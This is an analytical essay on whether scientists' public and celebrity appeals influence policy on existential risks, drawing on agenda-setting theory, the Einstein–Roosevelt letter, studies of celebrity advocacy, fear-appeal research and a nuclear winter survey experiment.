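# Whether Celebrity and Media Appeals by Scientists Move Policy on Existential Risks

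## What would count as moving policy?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly that meaning in 2002, though scientists had worried about such outcomes since at least the first nuclear weapons. "Catastrophic risk" is a broader term that also includes disasters people would survive. The literature covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and advanced AI. For most of them, researchers still disagree about whether the worst case would cause human extinction or kill a great many people but leave survivors.

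Scientists who fear an existential risk can go to government through expert channels, such as advisory committees, national academies or private conversations with ministers. Many have also made public appeals, which try to influence policy by addressing the public or the media, either instead of officials or as well as them. Whether such appeals work depends heavily on what "work" means. A spike in newspaper coverage and a ratified treaty are both results, and it is easy to present coverage as if it were a change in policy.

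Existential risks are hard to campaign on, for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), and there are no examples of human extinction. The odds are also uncertain. Estimates rest more on models and expert judgement than on past cases, so opponents can usually find a qualified person with a lower estimate. Prevention benefits everybody, including people not yet born, while the burden falls now on particular firms, ministries or armed forces. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) point out in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that activists who try to lessen a social risk are supplying a public good, and they face the usual obstacles to collective action because people benefit whether or not they help.

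### Four kinds of appeal

A celebrity scientist is a scientist known to the general public, whose fame gives them an audience outside their specialism. Their influence comes from recognition and presumed expertise, but they have less expertise the further the message is from their field. A celebrity advocate, such as an actor or a musician, is famous for something other than science and brings an audience without the expertise. Mass-audience dramas (films, television plays, novels) can show the catastrophe, giving people a vivid example where history has none. The last kind of appeal is the collective statement (an open letter, petition or declaration), which draws its force from the number or standing of its signatories, so even readers who cannot follow the argument can see how many people support it.

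These kinds of appeal overlap in practice. One famous signatory may draw most of the coverage of an open letter, and scientists advise on films. Distinguishing them is still useful because evidence about one kind does not apply to another. Even if actors can raise money for a charity, physicists may not be able to change a defence budget.

### From attention to implementation

An appeal may have effects at any of six steps, and each calls for its own evidence.

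| Step | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the warning | Audience figures, news coverage |
| Opinion | People change their view of the danger or the remedy, or rank the issue higher | Polls with the same question before and after |
| Agenda | The issue joins the short list that officials are working on | Briefings, staff time, internal papers |
| Symbolic action | Officials give a speech, hold a hearing, pass a resolution or make a voluntary pledge | The public record |
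| Binding action | A law, treaty, budget or enforceable rule changes what people must or can do | Legal texts and appropriations |
| Implementation | Agencies, firms or armies do what the rule requires | Inspections, spending, equipment built or scrapped |

The row on opinion covers both which side people take on an issue and its salience, meaning how important they think it is compared with other issues. Either can change without the other.

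The later steps are generally harder, but an appeal can skip some of the earlier ones. An adviser with the right access can put a matter on a president's agenda when the public has never heard of it. Success at one step also doesn't guarantee success at the next. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a research review for the Brookings Institution, treats agenda setting, adoption and implementation as separate phases that can each fail in different ways. Some scholars cited in the review divide the process into an "agenda window", in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a later "decision window", in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt it. A famous warning may have little influence on that bargaining, which depends heavily on vetoes and party numbers.

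Framing can change at any step on the ladder, so it is not a step itself. Framing a danger means choosing what to present it as being about, which suggests who is responsible and what they should do. A campaign might lose a vote but still leave everyone arguing in its terms, or it might win attention with a frame that officials ignore. Signé cites Schiff's 2024 study of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led congressional attention when the discussion was about economics but not when it was about ethics, even though Congress was growing more interested in ethics over the same period.

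### Windows, cycles and cascades

The best-known account of when policy changes is by the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a decision becomes possible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the framework is for ambiguous situations, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way, and this describes most existential risks rather well.

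According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most policy windows close before anyone can exploit them, and attention often moves on before officials can consider options from scratch. Someone must therefore have prepared a solution beforehand, and a scientist who wins public attention without a proposal ready has done perhaps half the job. Birkland's research, which Signé summarises, found that a crisis or accident opens a window only under some conditions, including clear causes and organised groups ready to mobilise.

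Attention also fades by itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed an issue-attention cycle for domestic problems. At first only experts and advocates are concerned. Then the public discovers the problem and reacts with alarm and great enthusiasm for fixing it. As people learn what real progress would cost, interest gradually declines, and the issue ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn). Public concern can rise quickly. When Gallup asked Americans in 1965 which three of ten national problems most deserved government attention, 17 percent included pollution; by April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 percent did, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*.

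Downs was working from impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government founded, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came at or just after the height of public concern. In five policy areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. So a brief burst of concern may produce agencies that outlast it. The measure is crude, since governments can reorganise an office without changing what it does. A shock such as a war can also raise public concern and prompt government action at the same time.

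Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief spreads because people keep hearing it and so find it more plausible. The process is partly informational, because people who know little about a subject take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. It is also partly reputational, because people endorse what seems to be the dominant view, whatever they privately think, to win approval or avoid censure. As doubters fall silent, the claim looks more solid, and the remaining doubters find it harder to hold out. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start such a process "availability entrepreneurs" and acknowledge that many of them sincerely believe in the danger.

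Neither motive requires anyone to check the claim, so a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) discusses a series of similar resignation statements by AI researchers, which drew from about 1 million to more than 100 million views, and concludes that having the largest audience was not evidence of being the most credible author. Kuran and Sunstein took their main examples from scares they thought overblown, but they also hold that a cascade can overcome apathy about a real problem or dampen concern about a very serious one. People with reliable information of their own are less likely to join a cascade. Hardly anyone has such information about human extinction, so the subject is probably prone to cascades of both alarm and complacency.

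### Testing for influence

If a famous scientist's warning moved policy, the government's decision should come after the warning and depart from where policy was already heading. Meeting both conditions is weak evidence by itself, because one event, such as an accident, often prompts both the warning and the decision.

Minutes, letters, diaries and drafts are better evidence of an appeal's influence than public statements. They can show what decision-makers read and what reasons they gave one another, which may differ from the reasons they gave the public. Records made at the time are more trustworthy than memoirs. Where possible, it also helps to compare the case with a country that the campaign never reached, an earlier attempt without the famous name, or a similar danger that no celebrity took up. Researchers also need to rule out other causes, such as a war, a change of government, a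 cheaper technology or a report that went through an expert channel. A decision rarely has only one cause, and claiming that an appeal was necessary to it is different from claiming that the appeal hastened it or altered its content.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember appeals that came before a major event and mostly forget those that nobody answered, so the success rate among well-known cases will overstate the rate among all appeals. Publicity looks more effective than quiet advice partly because campaigners and institutions have reasons to tell flattering stories, while an adviser who settled a matter privately may leave no account of it.

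### Einstein's letter of 1939

Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium is a good practice case because it is well documented and the popular version is familiar. DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, a teaching page of the US National Archives, gives that version, saying the letter "is credited with launching" what became the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote privately to Roosevelt rather than appealing to the public, so the case tests fame and access without publicity.

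Scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. The US Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* records that physicists in America who saw the military implications first approached the Army and the Navy, which gave them no money. According to the National Archives' *Einstein Letter*, a group that included several refugees from Hitler turned to Einstein in the summer of 1939 because he was internationally famous and already knew the Roosevelts. He worked on the text with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. The National Archives page describes a letter drafted for Einstein's signature, whereas the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* says he was deeply involved in writing and revising it. The letter warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and urged the government to support research, as Einstein believed Germany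 was doing.

Einstein's fame did not get his letter to Roosevelt read quickly. The letter is dated 2 August and reached Roosevelt on 11 October, by which time Europe was at war. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to the president, held it back until he could get a meeting because he feared Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand it, then read it to him with comments of his own. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funds, and Sachs persuaded him only in a second conversation, over breakfast the next morning, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*.

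The timing and the documents both indicate that the letter had some effect. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), written on 19 October, the president told him, "I found this data of such import that I have convened a Board". The new Advisory Committee on Uranium met two days later. The approach to the armed services, made without Einstein's name or Sachs's access, had failed, but this is only a rough comparison because war broke out between the two attempts. Fame and access were also not enough by themselves. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts that Niels Bohr, who was nearly as famous as Einstein, reached both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 with a plan to avert a nuclear arms race, but failed.

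The letter obtained little. The committee asked for four tons of graphite and, if early experiments went well, 50 tons of uranium oxide. Some of its other recommendations came to nothing, according to the official history of 1945, the Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The first funding came in February 1940, when Columbia University received $6,000 for chain-reaction research. Private foundations paid for most of the work on isotope separation and chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The historian Wellerstein (2014) writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The letter skipped the steps of attention and opinion, reached the agenda, and secured a very modest budget.

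The large programme had other causes. In July 1941 a British group called the MAUD Committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls this the most influential study of the bomb's feasibility, partly because its scientists had high credibility with Roosevelt and with Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Lyman Briggs, chairman of the uranium committee, had put the British reports in his safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant crossed from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, according to the Nuclear Museum. (Bush had received a draft by another route in July, so Oliphant's part may be smaller than the anecdote suggests.)

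Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. A month later, an American review estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million, at least 8,000 times the first grant. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Roosevelt wrote his "OK" on 19 January 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

Historians and museums still disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital. Wellerstein thinks the outcome might have been much the same without it, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission, something like the committee might have started anyway, and the push came from Britain. In the museum's favour, the committee gave uranium research a place in government, which Bush could take over and strengthen in 1940. But Bush's own organisation did not depend on the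 letter, and it was the committee's chairman who kept the reports in his safe. The letter very probably led to the committee but is much less likely to have led to the bomb, although this can't be tested.

The letter's warning about a German bomb had more lasting influence than the funding it secured. Roosevelt summed up Sachs's purpose as "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and fear of a German bomb was still driving the work in 1942. That fear cannot be credited solely to the letter either, since the other refugee physicists shared it. Einstein came to regret his part, and said he would never have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail.

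After the bombings, the US government publicized the letter by slipping mimeographs of it into many early copies of its official report on the project. Wellerstein reads this as partly self-justification, because few people would object to a bomb that a celebrated genius and well-known pacifist had thought necessary. The story also suited Einstein, because it increased his importance and therefore his potential influence.

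## Do celebrities win attention for a cause, and does it reach decisions?

Einstein's name helped get a private letter to a president, but most celebrity campaigning is public. Most research on it concerns actors, musicians and athletes who campaign for aid charities, wildlife or health care. Hardly any of this research covers scientists or human extinction, so it offers only indirect evidence about appeals on existential risks.

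Celebrity advocacy is common. Harvey (2014), in *Celebrity Power*, cites a count from *Star Power* (Thrall and colleagues, 2008) in which 63 percent of celebrities were engaged in advocacy. *Star Power* examined news coverage of hundreds of celebrities and the tactics of 53 environmental groups. Markham (2014), in *Celebrity Advocacy and Public Engagement*, considers the study fairly strong evidence that celebrity advocacy does little to raise awareness in any way that leads to public engagement or tangible support.

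### How long the attention lasts

Celebrities can get a cause into the news for a few days. Harvey counted the daily stories on an issue in newspapers and broadcast transcripts, then compared ordinary days with the day a celebrity or politician did something to publicise the issue and the day after. In March 2012 the actor George Clooney made a secret trip to Sudan, where fighting had driven thousands of people to shelter in caves. He then testified to Congress, met President Obama and crossed a police line at the Sudanese embassy, where officers arrested him.

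American broadcasters normally ran about six stories a day on Sudan in that period. Clooney's activities added about 18, while Obama acting alone added about three, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. Harvey concludes from cases like this that celebrities produce larger spikes than politicians do, but the margin of error on Obama's figure is so wide that his true effect could have been as large as Clooney's. Much of the coverage was also about Clooney himself. On the peak day, 94 of 125 broadcast stories concerned his arrest, which continued to dominate coverage for about a week.

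Angelina Jolie's 2006 campaign for education in Africa had the same weakness. Her interviews and appearances added about 12 broadcast stories a day to the usual two. When she and Brad Pitt made news together, chiefly by going to Namibia to have a baby, the increase was 54, and newspaper coverage of African education did not rise. Harvey presents both cases as "victories", so they show what celebrities can do at their best.

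Leas, Althouse and colleagues (2016), in *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, tracked more closely how attention faded. On 28 February 2016 the actor Leonardo DiCaprio used his Oscar acceptance speech, before 34.5 million live viewers, to call climate change "the most urgent threat facing our entire species". They used past data to forecast how many tweets, searches and news articles would have mentioned climate change or global warming without the speech, and took the difference as its effect. That day there were more than 250,000 tweets, 636 percent above the forecast. Google searches for "climate change" were 261 percent above it that day, 78 percent the day after and 39 percent four days later. News articles rose by 54 percent, but the margin of error ran from a large fall to a large rise, so the speech had no clear effect on the news.

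The percentages look more impressive than the totals. There were about 320,000 searches for the two terms combined, fewer than one for every hundred live viewers. Leas and colleagues calculate that the jump in tweets was 3.2 times the daily average during the 2015 UN climate conference. But that conference lasted thirteen days, so it probably generated more tweets in total, and it ended in an agreement between governments.

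People looked up what DiCaprio had mentioned. Searches for "hottest year" more than quadrupled, while searches for remedies he had left out, such as electric cars, stayed at their usual level. He had urged people to "stop procrastinating" but proposed no particular policy, so those who became interested had no obvious measure to support. Leas and colleagues leave open whether such speeches change anybody's opinion.

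Most political remarks by entertainers get a much weaker response. *From Entertainment to Engagement?* (Klüser, 2025) analysed Instagram posts by well-known entertainers and influencers from 2020 to 2023, and found that political posts were sporadic and generally drew less engagement from followers. *Measuring The Effectiveness of Celebrity Activism* (Barojan, 2022) compared eight American cases. In some, celebrities chose a cause and ran their own campaign, while in others they lent their names, usually at somebody's request. Both kinds got similarly broad coverage, but more of the coverage focused on the cause when celebrities ran their own campaigns. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from only eight cases.

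### Who is listening

For *Signifying the public*, the social scientists Dan Brockington and Spencer Henson used two surveys, of 1,111 and 1,999 people, and nine focus groups to study how the British public responds to celebrity advocacy, mainly for development charities. Two-thirds of respondents could not link any celebrity with seven well-known charities, including Oxfam, Amnesty International and the Red Cross, according to the university release *Celebrity promotion of charities 'is largely ineffective', says research* (2014). People mostly supported a charity because of something in their own or their family's lives. The release also describes research by Martin Scott, who held focus groups with 108 people and asked almost half of them to keep diaries about poorer countries. Only 6 percent of the diary entries concerned celebrities' humanitarian work, and nearly all of those came in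 the run-up to Comic Relief, a televised charity appeal.

Brockington reports that 74 percent of respondents in the surveys nevertheless believed that other people paid more attention to celebrity than they did themselves, while 3 percent believed that others paid less. (Marketing Week's *Celebrity endorsements fail to boost engagement with charities* (2014) gives the first figure as 87 percent.) Most people can truthfully say they pay less attention than average if a small group follows celebrities avidly, so Brockington goes a little too far in calling this pattern impossible. Still, only about a fifth of people spent more than five minutes a week reading or talking about celebrity, so respondents were probably overestimating one another's interest.

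Using data from an earlier British project on media use, Markham found that about one person in seven followed celebrities avidly. This group would make a poor base for a campaign, because its members were the least likely to vote and were unlikely to take any public action, even signing a petition. They were also disproportionately young, and Markham does not claim that following celebrities made them inactive. In Brockington's focus groups, the people keenest on celebrity were the least interested in celebrities' good causes, while those who welcomed celebrity advocacy tended to like the cause already.

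Ipsos' *Political causes and celebrities polling* (2025), a more recent poll of 1,100 Britons, had similar results. Sixty percent said they had never paid attention to a celebrity supporting a political cause. Among the 254 who had noticed one backing a cause they shared, 37 percent said it increased their support and 55 percent said it made no difference. Among the 176 who had noticed one backing a cause they opposed, 23 percent said they became more opposed and 9 percent less opposed. Twenty-one percent of respondents included academics among the people they most trusted on political issues, while 5 percent included celebrities, so a scientist's message may be trusted less if a celebrity delivers it. However, the poll relies on people's own reports of what influenced them, and someone who thinks celebrities sway only other people would report no effect even after being swayed.

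### Changing minds

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to see different messages. In *Can Celebrities Set the Agenda?*, Nownes divided 562 university students into four groups. One read a news story about health care, another read the same story with added remarks by the retired American football star Peyton Manning, a third solved word puzzles on health care, and the fourth saw nothing. Students who read the Manning version had a 17 percent probability of naming health care as the country's most important problem, compared with about 10 percent for the other students. The plain story and the puzzles had no significant effect, so simply reminding students of the subject was not enough.

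This is thin evidence that a celebrity can raise an issue's salience. The result only just reached statistical significance, Manning was extremely popular in the region, and the students answered immediately after reading. Nownes describes the effects as "far from huge" and acknowledges that the experiment cannot show whether they last.

He and Lee (2026), in *How endorser attributes influence conservation communication*, compared a star with a more obviously qualified messenger. They showed 550 people in Guangzhou shopping malls one of two short films about China's ban on ivory trading. The narration was identical, but the basketball player Yao Ming presented one film and a police officer presented the other. Viewers of the officer's film were slightly more favourable to the ban, but the two groups did not differ in what they intended to do. Everyone saw one of the films, so the trial can't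 show whether either worked better than no film, and the researchers again measured responses straight after viewing. Viewers' willingness to spread the message was associated with the presenter's attractiveness, while their willingness to act on it was more closely associated with credibility.

He and Lee also cite a review of 79 environmental campaigns that found limited evidence that celebrity endorsement works. A celebrity may even distract from the message. Faunalytics' *The Effectiveness of Celebrities in Conservation Marketing* summarises an experiment in which people were more willing to engage with conservation adverts that featured celebrities but less likely to remember the message.

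Winning people over to one side of a dispute is harder than getting them to rank an issue higher. In Harvey's experiment, celebrities persuaded people more easily on less divisive issues and when they had allied themselves with credible advocacy groups. Dolan (2024), in *Taylor Swift's political endorsement*, reports an experiment with young people that attached the singer's name to a policy. Fewer respondents disagreed with the policy when it carried her name, but the number who agreed barely rose.

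The largest body of data, from ten experiments with 85,191 respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic, is less encouraging. Baxter-King et al. (2025) found that endorsements polarised people according to how their party saw the endorser, backfired or had no effect. When plain information had an effect, it moved supporters of both parties in the same direction. The endorsers were not necessarily celebrities, and COVID was an unusually partisan subject. Celebrity support is probably safer when the parties have not yet taken sides on a danger.

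### When coverage reaches parliament

Coverage that changes few voters' minds could still influence politicians, who follow the news closely. Research on this influence long looked contradictory, partly because scholars were measuring different things. Walgrave (2008), in *Again the almighty mass media*, separates the symbolic agenda, which is what politicians say they care about and will do, from the substantive agenda of legislation and budgets. Scholars who studied the symbolic agenda found a rather large media influence on it.

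Several studies closer to actual decisions found much less media influence. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, describe work by Walker on three safety laws that passed the US Senate, which found that *New York Times* coverage followed the legislative process instead of leading it. Kingdon based his account of policy windows on interviews with Washington insiders, and concluded from them that examples of media importance were fairly rare and that the media mostly "report what is going on in government". If coverage often follows legislation, celebrities who speak up while a bill is moving will look more influential than they are.

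Later work finds more media influence. According to *Do the Media Set the Parliamentary Agenda?* (2016), most single-country studies find that parliaments take up issues after the media cover them. In *When the media matter for politics*, Vliegenthart and Walgrave used eight years of Belgian data and also found an effect on parliamentary action, though its size depended on a range of conditions. Much of this evidence comes from matching news stories with parliamentary records, where taking up an issue can mean no more than asking a minister a question. A question puts the issue on the agenda and may lead to symbolic action, but it is weak evidence that coverage changes laws or budgets.

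Members of parliament describe the media as a stronger influence than the records suggest. They may know of unrecorded effects, or they may overrate the media, much as the British public seems to overrate celebrity. Officials who overrate publicity may still act on their belief that it matters.

### Access without an audience

This gives celebrities a second way to influence decisions. Officials who believe that voters listen to a star have a reason to meet the star, whether or not voters do listen. The star can then bring along campaigners who would not otherwise have got a meeting, and the campaigners present the proposal.

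Campaigners say that celebrities regularly help them reach senior decision-makers. One told Brockington that bringing a celebrity gets you a meeting with the политician or their chief of staff, instead of someone two or three levels down. Brockington also cites a report by Brendan Cox, based on more than 300 interviews, which recommended celebrities for short campaigns that "want to simulate mass public support" and have no time to build it. John Prendergast, the activist who worked with Clooney on Sudan, had served in the Clinton administration and knew the rebel leaders personally, but he said he would not have got a 45-minute meeting with Obama without Clooney. A scientist with a famous ally would be in much the same position, since the scientist would supply the expertise and the ally would secure the meeting.

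Street (2024), in *Do Celebrities Make Policy?*, quotes the U2 singer Bono as saying that politicians let him in because "I represent quite a large constituency of people", and that they have this in mind when he knocks on their doors. Nobody elected Bono to represent these people, and he has an interest in believing his own account.

A simpler explanation is that politicians enjoy meeting stars. Another of Brockington's campaigners insisted that "they all love to meet celebrities". Either motive would get a celebrity a meeting, but only if the official had heard of them. Madonna achieved little when she took up political causes in Malawi, which Street attributes to the country's leaders not knowing who she was. Access also doesn't guarantee that the official will do what the celebrity wants. The organisers of Band Aid, the charity record of 1984, could not persuade Margaret Thatcher to drop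 the sales tax on it.

### Marcus Rashford and Bono

Street tests celebrity influence with a distinction from the political scientist Lena Partzsch. A celebrity has "power with" others when supporting an existing campaign or policy, and "power over" an outcome when they change it, though the coverage can look the same in both cases.

In 2020 the footballer Marcus Rashford campaigned for the British government to provide free school meals during the holidays. The government refused at first, then gave way, and one front page read "Rashford 1 Johnson 0". Street points out that this shows only a correlation. The prime minister's spokesperson merely welcomed Rashford's contribution to the debate, the children's minister said she was responsible for the change, and some reports gave much of the credit to MPs who had backed the campaign.

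The case for "power over" is still fairly good. The government opposed the spending and risked political capital by reversing itself. Lee Cain, who had run the prime minister's press operation, told the official COVID inquiry that the government had resisted at first because it did not understand what families were going through. The MPs' support is a separate explanation only if they would have acted without Rashford, and Street suggests that they may have been worried about their own popularity and joined a campaign that already had wide support. Rashford had an audience of 9 million Instagram followers and first-hand knowledge of the issue, having relied on free school meals as a child. He probably did bring about the reversal, largely by making MPs nervous, though ministers' internal papers might show otherwise.

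Bono's record is longer and harder to judge. Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel the debts of poor countries, recruited him in the 1990s. Harvey recounts that Bono's newspaper article and an appearance at a televised music awards ceremony in 1999 drew a response from Prime Minister Tony Blair and Chancellor Gordon Brown. At the 2005 G8 summit in Scotland, Bono spent an hour lobbying President George W. Bush and pressed for the final communiqué to include malaria and girls' education. Admirers have credited him with single-handedly tripling the American budget for Africa.

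People in government, however, say that the G8's policy on debt was already under way, and that Bono, his fellow musician Bob Geldof and the Live 8 concerts helped get it "over the line". That would be "power with", and it could still have made the package larger or quicker. Bono also had much more than fame. He set up a lobbying organisation in 2002, formed alliances across party lines, let politicians use him to add glamour to their policies, and later hired a former Labour MP. Street concludes that this sort of influence differs little from ordinary lobbying, where insiders with resources do best. Nobody knows how much the organisation would have achieved without a famous leader.

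Barojan could not identify any case in which celebrity activism alone changed domestic policy in the United States. The closest case is Kim Kardashian's successful appeal for clemency for a prisoner, Alice Marie Johnson, a decision that a president can take alone and that bound nobody else. Celebrities were prominent in the British opposition to the Iraq War but, in Street's judgement, had no influence on the key decision-makers. Rashford was asking ministers to extend an existing school meals scheme, whereas the war's opponents wanted a government to abandon the centre of its foreign policy. Among requests about existential risks, funding a telescope to look for asteroids is closer to Rashford's request, and giving up a class of nuclear weapons is closer to what the war's opponents wanted.

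## Do frightening messages build support for policy?

Warnings about existential risks, whether from actors or physicists, tell people that something terrible may happen. Psychologists call messages that try to persuade by arousing fear "fear appeals", and have tested hundreds of them since the 1950s, mostly on subjects such as smoking, road safety and disease. A typical fear appeal describes a harm and then recommends something the reader can do to avoid it. Scientists who warn about nuclear war or AI can easily describe the harm, but recommending an action is harder because hardly anyone in the audience can do much about either danger.

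### A threat and a way out

Early research gave campaigners reason to be cautious about using fear. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that in 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages. Some people stopped paying attention, some became hostile to the communicator, and others forgot the message or played down the threat.

Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain when such reactions occur. People who feel threatened consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they are capable of taking it. If they think so, they control the danger by taking the action. If they don't, they control their fear by resisting the message, as *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* explains. A smoker frightened of cancer can stop smoking, but someone frightened of human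 extinction who writes to a member of parliament has little reason to expect the letter to prevent it. The theory therefore gives scientists another reason to have a proposal ready, because without one the public may stop listening.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with a group who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

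Messages that offered an effective or manageable remedy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did not. Threats without a remedy were therefore about half as persuasive, but they did not backfire on average, as the stronger version of the theory predicts. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that backfired on average, though some did in individual experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and others in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

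Some of the detailed results are discouraging for anyone warning about extinction. Raising the level of fear from moderate to high made no difference (−0.05, from 21 samples), so describing the end of humanity may persuade no better than describing a very large disaster. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm had an average effect of 0.23 and no clear effect on behaviour, while those that also stressed the reader's own risk averaged 0.39. Warnings about existential risks convey severity well, but people may find it hard to feel personally at risk from something that has never happened. However, fear appeals worked better for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), and signing a petition is a one-time action.

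These results may not carry over to policy. Health was the subject of 202 of the samples, and there the person who acts usually gets much of the benefit. Only 13 concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.45. Even on health, frightening messages change opinions more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version made no difference.

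### Climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can stop it and much of the harm lies in the future. In two studies reported in *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) found that frightening climate images were good at attracting attention but generally ineffective at getting people personally engaged.

O'Neill (2008), in *An iconic approach to representing climate change*, questioned people before and after a workshop on six things that climate change might affect. Experts had drawn attention to three of them, including the West Antarctic Ice Sheet and ocean circulation. These three tended to leave people feeling helpless or bored. People engaged more with the other three (polar bears, London and an English wetland), which came from focus groups and a survey of non-experts. But participants also found the experts' examples too scientific or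 complex, so fear may not have been what put them off.

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, suggested why a dire warning might backfire. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. News of a coming catastrophe threatens that belief, and they can protect it by doubting the news. In one of the two experiments, half of the 45 online participants unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the rest unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail", according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Dire messages produced more scepticism in the group nudged towards believing in a just world. Groups of about 22 people are too small to establish how large the effect is or whether it would appear again.

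Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to one of 11 messages and exercises that experts had proposed or to a comparison group that read a literary passage. The most effective approach differed across the four outcomes they measured.

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain over the comparison group |
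|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer in place and time | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information on social media | A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences | 12.1% |
| Tree planting | None | None |

The doom message increased willingness to share even among people who generally did not believe in climate change. But it reduced support for policy among people whose initial belief was very low to moderate. It also reduced tree planting, the only outcome that required real effort. Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page. Several of the longer exercises also reduced tree planting, perhaps because participants lost patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted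 for the time each approach took, five of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, but the doom message did not.

Both this study and the work on imagery suggest that frightening messages are best at getting attention, the first of the six steps from a warning to an implemented policy. A scientist who judges a frightening message by how widely people share it will probably overestimate its effect on policy.

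Experience is also an unreliable guide to what works. In a linked forecasting exercise, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote feedback on people's carbon footprints, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that it did not change behaviour.

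### Nuclear winter

Experiments on existential risks themselves are rare. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) tested a warning about the global cooling and famine that could follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Scientists had made the idea famous through a campaign in the 1980s. Ingram works at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

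In January 2023 the centre surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics on its likely effects. The graphics were based on research that estimated a full-scale war between America and Russia could starve five billion people. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia detonated three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

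In both the United States and Britain, about 21 percent of people who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with about 18 percent of those who had. Ingram presents this drop of three or four people in every hundred as relative falls of 16 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Britain, which sound larger. The drop passes the usual test of statistical significance only when the two countries are combined, although the report describes its figures as significant.

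The report's summary gives more emphasis to a one-third fall in support for retaliation among voters for the governing parties. Support fell from 24.6 to 15.8 percent among American Democrats, and from 33.3 to 22.3 percent among British Conservatives. But Democrats account for all of the American change. Among other Americans, 62 people supported retaliation without the graphics and 65 did with them. The graphics may have persuaded only Democrats, or the difference between Democrats and other Americans may be partly chance.

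A one-minute warning probably made people somewhat less willing to use nuclear weapons, in a scenario designed to make them angry with Russia. The implications for policy are less clear, because the public would have no vote on whether to retaliate, and the survey did not ask about anything voters could press for in peacetime, such as smaller arsenals. The people who saw the graphics had also just estimated how many would starve in a nuclear war, so the questions may have contributed to the effect.

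### AI extinction

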